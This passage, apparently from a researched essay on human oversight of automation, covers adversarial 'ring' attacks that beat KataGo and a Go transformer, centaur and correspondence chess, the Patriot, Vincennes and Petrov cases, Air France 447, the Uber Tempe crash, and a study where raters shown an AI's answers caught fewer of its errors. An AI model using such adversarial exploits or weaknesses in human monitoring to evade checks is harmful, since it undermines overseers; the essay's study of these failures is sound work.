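| Nine rounds of attack and repair | a few per cent at most | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 467% |

The last compute figure is high because the transformer had relatively little training and its attacker built on the original adversary. The extra training for the attack took less compute than training the transformer.

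Pelrine reproduced several of the new attacks by hand. Using the large ring, he beat the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits on his third attempt, and he found the transformer even easier to beat. He failed to make the two-stone trick work when KataGo had 256 visits or more.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a known attack takes little computing, but finding enough different attacks to train against takes a lot. In their arms race, the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence. The convolutional design has been ruled out as the sole cause of the vulnerability. They suspect training by self-play, but do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design could solve the problem.

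*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a later design that combines the two kinds of network. It cut the original adversary's average success rate from 70 to 24 per cent, but in Tseng and colleagues' experiments, good results against an old attack did not carry over to new ones. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such methods made programs harder to exploit in a two-player game, but a newly trained opponent still learned to beat every one of them more than half the time.

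### What strength leaves out

KataGo's results against strong players did not reveal this weakness. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. Rings are so rare in ordinary games that even a very high failure rate on them barely affects KataGo's average result. That average is therefore a poor guide to how the program will do against an opponent who can produce a ring in every game.

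The transformer became vulnerable to the original attack early in its training and showed no sign of becoming less vulnerable as its play improved. An early version of KataGo sometimes escaped a similar trap because, like a human beginner, it made many unnecessary defensive moves.

These findings apply most directly where someone is trying to make a system fail and can practise on a copy of it. They do not mean that KataGo often blunders in normal play. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

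Tseng and colleagues call a system *human-robust* if an all-knowing observer could never get a substantially better result by handing some of the system's decisions to an ordinarily skilled person. None of the Go programs they tested met this standard, because even an amateur could make the saving move almost every time. A real team would have no all-knowing observer to say when the person should take over. KataGo's confidence stays high until the ring is almost lost, so the person would have to know about rings and watch for them.

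### Human-computer teams in chess

Chess players have worked with machines for much longer. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov promoted games in which each player could consult a computer. "Freestyle" tournaments followed, in which people teamed up with chess programs, known as *engines*. Players called these teams *centaurs*. Scharre later used the word for military teams that combine a machine's speed with human flexibility, and recommended them wherever possible.

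*The Rise and Fall*, a history of centaur chess, quotes Kasparov's lesson from these tournaments. He thought a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a powerful machine alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process. The human players chose openings that suited their engines or exposed weaknesses in the opponent's, and they decided which engine to follow when their engines recommended different moves. This helped because the engines of the time still made mistakes that a person could find.

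### Correspondence chess today

The best current evidence on the value of a human partner comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days to consider each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows players to use engines. An undated article in its magazine, *Amici*, claimed that human experience still added more than letting an engine search for longer. The article's example was a game from 2000, so it offers little evidence about modern engines.

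Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, says in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) that a person can still contribute a plan. When the pawn structure is fixed, he recommends studying every grandmaster game with the same kind of structure. He also says that players need engines to compete, and he attributes a poor Russian result in the Correspondence Chess Olympiad mainly to sanctions that kept players from getting powerful computers.

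According to an article posted on Slashdot, 119 of the 136 games in Edwards's championship were draws, and human error decided some of the others. A user in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* counted 126 draws and no wins in the 33rd championship, 13 draws and no wins so far in the 34th, and 136 draws and one win in the 2024 candidates' tournament. The loser of that game played a serious blunder that was not among the engine's top five moves. This is one user's account, but it suggests that the person made the team worse in the only decisive game.

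The large number of draws does not prove that the human partners contribute nothing. Both sides are teams of a person and engines, so equally useful partners could cancel each other out. Chess may also be a draw with good play, in which case even an excellent partner could not beat a sound defence. A direct test would match a champion and his engines against a novice who used the same engines on the same hardware and always played the engines' first choice.

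Players disagree about how a match between a correspondence chess champion and a top engine would end. In *Correspondence ICCF Champion Vs Top Engine ?* (2021), a forum discussion, one contributor predicted 100 draws in 100 games against the engine Stockfish. Another thought game databases would give the human side an advantage, but said that he had often been able to improve on Stockfish 9's moves and now found this much harder. In *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, a former highly ranked player argued that people can find errors in published openings and compare several engines whose strengths they know. None of this is experimental evidence, but it suggests that any remaining human advantage lies mostly in preparing the game and choosing the tools.

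### When a partner improves the result

A partner who overrules an engine can correct its mistakes but can also spoil its good moves. The team gains only if the corrections outweigh the damage:

net gain = machine errors corrected − correct machine moves spoiled

Suppose an engine makes one serious mistake in 1,000 moves and a human partner catches half of them, preventing an average of 0.5 mistakes per 1,000 moves. If the partner also spoils good moves at a rate of 0.0004, HEART's figure for a highly practised task, that adds about 0.4 mistakes, so the team makes slightly fewer than the engine alone. If the engine improves to one mistake in 10,000 moves, the same partner prevents 0.5 mistakes per 10,000 moves and adds about four.

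The figures are illustrative, and some chess mistakes do more damage than others, but the figures show why a partner who once helped can become a liability even if he plays as well as before. To remain useful, he must intervene less often or know where the engine is likely to be wrong. He also needs time to act, which he has at five days a move but not in a game played in seconds. Against a cyclic attack in Go, an amateur who recognises the ring of stones could still rescue a program that outplays him everywhere else on the board.

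## Air defence: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Vincennes shootdown of 1988

A correspondence chess player has days to overrule a machine, but an air-defence crew has minutes or seconds. The crew can kill friendly forces or civilians by firing at the wrong target, but the people it is protecting may die if it holds fire on a real missile.

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that entered service in 1984. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van in which two operators watch a display. Software tracks objects in the sky and classifies them as aircraft or as one of several types of missile. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot (a human in the loop). In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it (a human on the loop).

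During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), these were two of only 11 engagements, and the other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. After the shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked the laboratory to explain why the crews had made such mistakes.

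### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, heading straight for the battery. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF's inquiry, says the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

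A system called *identification friend or foe* (IFF) should have prevented the mistake. The battery sends a radio signal, and a transponder in a friendly aircraft answers it. The Tornado did not answer the battery's encrypted signal, most likely because its transponder had lost power, which could happen without any warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to check for it, possibly because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The missing equipment also left the crew without a full picture of the surrounding air traffic. With that picture, they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

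The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence, although Hawley gives less than ten seconds. Their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and did not focus on spotting false alarms. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and were not negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

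### The F/A-18

Commanders now wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), they left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

Ten days after the Tornado was shot down, two F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. According to Central Command's account, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook Lieutenant Nathan White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for its own position. Each report made the operators more confident in the others.

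An officer at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted the batteries to prepare to fire, but had forgotten, or did not know, that they were in automatic mode. Because of the precaution taken after the Tornado shootdown, the order amounted to a command to fire, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

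The two accounts differ on what the radar had detected. Central Command concluded that operators had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track, and that the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for a target. He also reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation unfair, and Central Command disciplined nobody.

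On either account, agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence of a real missile than it seemed. If two radars each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of showing a false missile, both would show one once in a million times. If the same cause misleads both, the chance may be close to one in a thousand. The batteries used the same kind of equipment, and their operators had heard each other's reports, so this was probably a common-cause failure.

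*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) adds details from unnamed Army sources. The crew could have called up data showing whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. About 100 miles further south, another battery's display also began showing the second F/A-18 as a missile. Officers there had orders to launch, but they had more time, examined the flight data and held fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White's jet saw 15 missiles on its display at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the display and did nothing. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

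None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so these accounts are hard to check. But Riggs had been with the battalion before the invasion and had seen false missile tracks himself. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, a battery in Jordan had met the same problem before the war, but nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

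### Why the crews believed the display

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared about 41,000 coalition flights with the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. Patriot mistakenly shot down two aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. If each flight counted as a demand on a safety function, that rate would be within the range for SIL 4, the strictest level. But those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a substantial share of a crew's alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is very low.

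The Board observed that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war. Hawley traces the mismatch to the 1970s, when the engagement logic for automatic mode was taken from Safeguard, a system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many kinds of aircraft and tracks are often ambiguous. Hawley took part in early studies that found automatic mode too brittle for use against aircraft, and the Army originally instructed crews not to use it.

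In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because they could not carry out all the steps of an engagement by hand in time. Hawley argues that Patriot's apparent success made the Army complacent. The Army kept using automatic mode while giving crews less training and staffing them with less experienced soldiers. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

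Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the study, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that the crews showed automation bias, but he put most of the responsibility on the designers of the system and the training. The crews had learned fixed drills and seldom practised judging doubtful cases. In his later report, he calls their performance brittle in the same sense as the software. He argues that an untrained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, even with somebody at the console.

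Hawley's study relied on inquiry documents, interviews and observation of training, so it can't show how much better a well-trained crew would have done with the same poor information. He had also warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, and the results supported the view he already held. But the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions, and a 2006 Army test provides further support. The test covered new software and a new coordination centre, both designed partly to prevent such shootdowns. Simulated attacks on friendly aircraft still occurred too often, and Hawley's team had already found that the test crews were not reaching their training goals.

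### The Vincennes: a correct reading and a mistaken crew

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite kind of mistake. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and military aircraft used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing steadily, but operators called out that it was descending towards the ship. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship's missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

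The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's statements with the ship's recordings. Its report suggested that stress had led operators to distort what they saw until it fitted the attack they expected, a process it called "scenario fulfillment". One operator had briefly picked up a military IFF code and attributed it to the airliner. After that, several crew members were convinced they were watching a fighter.

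The Vincennes's displays made it easier for the crew to think that the climbing aircraft was descending. Altitude appeared as a number on small screens, but not on the large ones that the captain and his senior officers watched. To see that the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare successive readings in the middle of a battle. Aegis had no way to flag an order that contradicted its data. An alert that the target was climbing might have helped, but correct altitude data would not by itself have identified the aircraft as an airliner.

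Hawley notes that human-factors researchers had widely discussed the Vincennes shootdown, yet the reviews of how soldiers worked with Patriot never mentioned it. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of human operators in air defence, later examined the Vincennes case alongside the Patriot shootdowns and those of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752.

### Petrov and the five missiles

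Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty on 26 September 1983 when the satellite warning system Oko reported an American missile launch. Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the moment was tense because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and the Soviet Union feared retaliation.

Oko soon showed five missiles. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with so few, since the Soviet Union would still have most of its arsenal to strike back with. He also had doubts about the system, which he knew was new. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, and no missiles arrived. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the flames of missile engines.

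Petrov doubted the alarm because of what he knew about nuclear strategy, and the satellite's error could not affect that knowledge. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable check, because a single anti-radiation missile aimed at a radar was a plausible attack. Petrov's reasoning would also have failed if the false alarm had shown hundreds of missiles. He later admitted that he had not been certain. His one correct decision does not show how often officers in his position would have decided correctly.

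| Case | Machine | People | Could one have corrected the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Wrong: displayed a missile | Wrong: fired | Possibly, if the crew had waited or had a fuller picture of the air traffic |
| White's F/A-18, 2003 | Wrong: displayed a missile | Wrong: readied the launchers in automatic mode | Possibly, but the crew had only seconds to check the flight data |
| The other F/A-18, 2003 | Wrong: displayed a missile | Right: held fire | Yes, the officers checked the flight data |
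| Vincennes, 1988 | Right: recorded a climb | Wrong: believed the aircraft was descending | Possibly, but the display was poor and Aegis gave no alert |
| Petrov, 1983 | Wrong: reported five missiles | Right: called it a false alarm | Yes, Petrov had independent grounds for doubt |

### Stopping the second error

Scharre's case for keeping a person involved does not depend on that person preventing every mistake. The sooner someone corrects a fault, the less damage it does, so an operator who notices it only after a wrong shot is still useful if he stops the next one. Scharre also adds up the potential damage across every system with the same flaw. In rough terms:

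expected wrong shots = number of systems × wrong shots per system per day × days until correction

Suppose 60 batteries, about the number in Iraq, each detect one convincing false missile a week and fire at it automatically. If commanders need two days to discover the fault, the batteries will fire about 17 wrong shots. A single battery with the same fault would fire about 0.3 on average in those two days. If crews reject half of the false missiles, the total halves, and it falls further if their doubts lead commanders to discover the fault sooner.

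In Iraq, people did not stop the second shootdown. Commanders had responded to the Tornado shootdown by putting the launchers on standby, and White died partly because of how that precaution worked. People did better afterwards, if Riggs's sources are right: crews refused to fire on the other F/A-18 and on 15 more tracks the next day. According to Hawley, the Air Force then withdrew Patriot units' permission to fire on their own authority, even in self-defence, and the units launched nothing more during the war. A system that fired at every track it displayed as a missile could have shot down many more aircraft.

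The evidence therefore supports Scharre's claim that people can limit the total damage, but it gives less support to relying on the operator at the console. The people who stopped further shootdowns had more time than the crews who fired, or had just learned that the display was unreliable. Scharre says effective control requires operators who can both predict where a system will fail and step in when it does. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could step in, but their training had given them little idea of where the system would fail.

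The ban on independent firing also created a risk, because it left too little time to deal with most ballistic missiles. No harm resulted because Iraq fired no more of them, which Hawley attributes to luck.

### When a human decision is only a formality

Critics of human supervision argue that a person with a few seconds to decide will usually approve the machine's choice. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes this argument in an April 2026 proposal to Congress. The group calls for a law that would give a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must react very quickly.

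The Patriot cases suggest that five seconds would not be enough. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute by one account and up to ten seconds by the other, and still fired. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but mainly because its changing flight path would have given the software better data. Extra time helps if new information arrives or if the operator has something independent to check. Patriot might also fall under the proposal's exception for defensive systems.

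The group's main concern is newer weapons that rely on machine learning. Patriot followed explicit rules, so investigators could work out afterwards why a descending Tornado jet met the system's criteria for a missile. A learned system has no such rules to read, so its errors would be harder to predict and correct.

Others reply that people make mistakes a machine would avoid. The Vincennes crew misread correct data, and in Iraq an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Patriot also performed well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success in nine engagements, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. Despite his criticisms, Hawley thinks a high degree of automation is necessary against a large salvo, because operators who checked every missile would be overwhelmed. Operators can trust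 a system too little as well as too much, and how much they should trust it depends on how many of the objects in the sky are hostile.

### Normal accidents

Better equipment and training would make such errors rarer, but Scharre and Hawley both doubt that these improvements would eliminate them. Both draw on *normal accident theory*, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee and are also tightly coupled, so that one event follows another with little time to intervene. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

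The loss of the Tornado fits this description well. It took a transponder fault with no cockpit warning, missing codes, delayed communications equipment, overly broad criteria and a route planned without regard to the Patriot's field of fire. Most of these would probably have been harmless alone. The crew had a procedure for flying with a failed IFF, but could not use it because they did not know theirs had failed.

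Some organisations run complex, dangerous systems with few accidents. Hawley's examples are air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks, whose crews stay alert to small signs of trouble. He thinks the Army's Patriot units fell short of that standard in 2003 and still did in 2017. He had predicted the problem in 1992, so it is hard to call the shootdowns wholly unforeseeable. He thinks researchers can predict fairly well what kinds of error a system will produce, but not when or how often they will occur. If so, the Army could not have known that it would shoot down a Tornado that night, but it could have trained its crews to expect a friendly aircraft that looked like a missile.

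Friendly fire has continued with other air-defence systems. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected safely (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown and a related near miss to many problems, some systemic. The War Zone had earlier examined the strain that Red Sea deployments put on crews in ships' combat information centres.

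## Air France 447 and the Uber test car: people taking over from automation

An air-defence crew expects an attack and has seconds to judge it, but an airline pilot in cruise or a test driver on a familiar route mostly watches a machine that nearly always works, and takes over when it doesn't. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people are badly suited to this second kind of job. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the hardest cases to the operator. Because the machine does the routine work, the operator loses the practice that would help with those cases. The operator also has to keep watching for faults that hardly ever occur.

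### Air France 447: three blocked probes

On 1 June 2009, Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were flying at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, recovered the flight recorders from the seabed 23 months later and published its findings in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

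An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes in which the air pressure rises as the aircraft flies faster. The A330 has three, and its computers compare their readings. Ice crystals probably blocked all three within about four seconds. Spare probes protect against a fault in one of them, but not against a common-cause failure like this one. The autopilot needs consistent airspeed readings, so it disconnected. The pilots' displays used the same probes, so the pilots also lost information they needed to take over.

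The probes had met requirements stricter than the certification standard, but most reported cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise had occurred in conditions the standard did not cover. Airbus and Air France had decided to replace the probes with a different model, and the first Air France aircraft received the new probes two days before the crash.

In normal operation, the A330's software prevents the pilots' inputs from causing a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. When the airspeed readings became unreliable, the software also switched to a mode without this protection.

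| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The less experienced co-pilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again, after 29 seconds |
| 2:10:51 | A continuous stall warning begins and lasts 54 seconds. The pilot sets maximum thrust and keeps pulling up |
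| Shortly after 2:11 | The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The aircraft could still fly when the autopilot disconnected. BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds without any pilot input and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude. The pilots mainly had to keep the wings level and add some thrust, which had locked slightly too low for level flight. No display showed wrong speeds for more than 61 seconds.

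### Why the pilots did not recognise the stall

Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. The co-pilot mostly held it up, and nobody in the cockpit mentioned a stall. The BEA identified several features of the cockpit that could have misled the pilots, though it can't know what they were thinking.

The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but they displayed no message about it. The screen listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control mode, along with a maximum speed but no minimum. The co-pilot may have feared that he was flying too fast. Almost a minute into the stall warning, he said he had the impression they had speed, then cut the thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on each pilot's display, vanished and reappeared several times, and at the critical moment its bars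 were directing the pilots to climb. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

The stall warning was confusing. It sounded twice for about a second or less just after the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots may have taken it for a false alarm. Later the stall became so severe that the measured speed fell below 60 knots, where the software discards the readings that trigger the warning, and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he then pulled up, which silenced it.

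The co-pilots had little relevant practice. The one flying had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, but only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. Neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. Their stall exercises were done at about 10,000 feet, and they knew beforehand that the stall warning was coming. The co-pilot flying had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed that season, but without the burst of failure messages he saw over the Atlantic.

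To find out whether this crew was unusual, the BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or similar A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. But the records showed no crew following the prescribed procedure, and four crews did not identify the problem. Most of the 13 crews seem to have managed by holding a normal cruise attitude or descending. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and crews in such events often thought it was false.

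Human takeover therefore usually worked, even though the procedure designers had relied on did not. The 13 cases cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because BEA included only events with enough records to study. For example, it left out a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM because there was no crew report. On that flight both pilots also pulled the nose up, but they responded to the stall warnings by pushing it down hard, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

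### Uber in Tempe: a pedestrian without a track history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, was following a mapped 11.2-mile loop with one employee in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal accident investigator, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

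The software sorted each object into a class and predicted its path from the usual behaviour of that class and from the object's earlier positions. When the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It treated an object in the class "other" as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
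| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of her movement. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

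At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not sound an alert when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as Uber permitted if that could still prevent a crash. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

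The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Immediate braking within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the limits made braking build up slowly. Braking at the full 7 metres per second squared at once would have reduced it to about 17 mph. The earlier confusion had a larger effect, because the car was about 50 metres away when the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within the same limits.

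### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had placed low on the centre console. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the collision.

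The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture", which had led to poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and no effective protection against automation complacency. Uber told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. A camera filmed them, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Uber switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The board also faulted Herzberg for crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona for weak oversight of testing.

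Uber had put two people in each car but cut this to one about five months before the crash, according to Streetsblog California's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019), which cites Bloomberg. The NTSB acknowledged that a new tablet had simplified monitoring, but found that removing the second person gave the remaining operator more to do and took away a safeguard.

The NTSB treats long visual distraction as a typical effect of complacency, so the operator's phone use can count as complacency even though it may seem too deliberate. The car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes and had already completed one loop of the route. The board found that fatigue was not a factor. Misplaced trust and lack of supervision are more likely explanations than worn-out attention.

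### Experiments on watching and taking over

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that attention declines during long watches. He had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of these after the first half-hour. Bainbridge cited his work as evidence that even a motivated person can't watch an uneventful display effectively for much more than half an hour.

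Complacency depends on how the machine behaves and on what else the person has to do. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system watched for engine faults. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people caught about 33 per cent of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low every ten minutes, they caught about 82 per cent. People whose only task was to monitor the engines did well in either case. People therefore monitor poorly when a machine's reliability is constant and they have another task to do. Both conditions applied to Uber's operator, who was watching a television show.

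Drivers also vary widely in how long they need to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at 70 mph when nothing urgent was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and generally longer if they had been reading. People react faster in an emergency, so these figures don't apply directly to the Tempe crash. But even the fastest time was more than nine times the 0.2 seconds between Uber's alert and the impact.

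Skills fade less uniformly than Bainbridge's argument might suggest. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental work of flying without automation, such as keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. The Air France co-pilots also struggled to diagnose the problem, but the first mistake was in handling the aircraft, when one of them pulled the nose up too hard.

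More recent evidence comes from people checking AI models' answers. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe, and took the most common answer from three raters. On items that the model got wrong, unassisted raters were right 36.7 per cent of the time, while raters who saw the model's three leading answers, with reasons, were right only 20.6 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy was similar, at 61.7 per cent with assistance and 62.5 per cent without, because assisted raters did better where the model was right. The comparison was observational, so it does not prove that the assistance caused the difference. The raters did not have to act within seconds, which suggests that time pressure is not the only reason people miss a machine's errors.

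### The case that automation makes travel safer

Defenders of automation can reply that these two accidents are weak evidence of its overall effect. Scharre assumes that autopilots have made air travel safer, though he offers no figures. The A330's stall protection is one way they could have done so, since while active it prevents the error that destroyed Flight 447. Investigators also learn much more about flights on which a handover fails than about those on which automation prevents a mistake.

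The argument also applies to roads. In testimony after the Tempe investigation, the NTSB said that 36,560 people had died in American road crashes in 2018, most of them in crashes linked directly to human error, and that automation could reduce the number. That total shows how much room there is for improvement, but it doesn't show how much a given system would achieve, and it leaves out the crashes that human drivers avoided.

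Bainbridge did not claim that automation makes systems more dangerous overall, so neither point refutes her. If automation removes most routine errors, failed handovers will make up a larger share of the remaining accidents. Handovers will also become rarer, so people will get even less practice at them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

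Flying has become safer as automation has spread, but engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and training have also improved. The trend is therefore good evidence that highly automated flying can be very safe, but weaker evidence of how much automation contributed to the improvement.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

BEA recommended regular practice in hand-flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude. It did not test this remedy, but its findings suggest that the content of the practice matters. The Air France pilots had encountered stalls and unreliable airspeed in the simulator, but not in forms that resembled the real event. The 747 experiment also implies that pilots need practice in working out what has failed, as well as in hand-flying. BEA noted that a simulator exercise does not surprise trainees who know the scenario, and surprise was a large part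 of the problem on Flight 447.

The evidence on attention monitoring is direct but mixed. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable self-driving car on a test track until it failed to avoid an obstacle. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28 per cent) still hit the obstacle while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it. Monitoring might have got Uber's operator to put her phone away, but it cannot guarantee that a watching driver will intervene. After the crash, Uber began monitoring operators in real time and put a second person back in each car. The NTSB said only that these steps began to address the problem.

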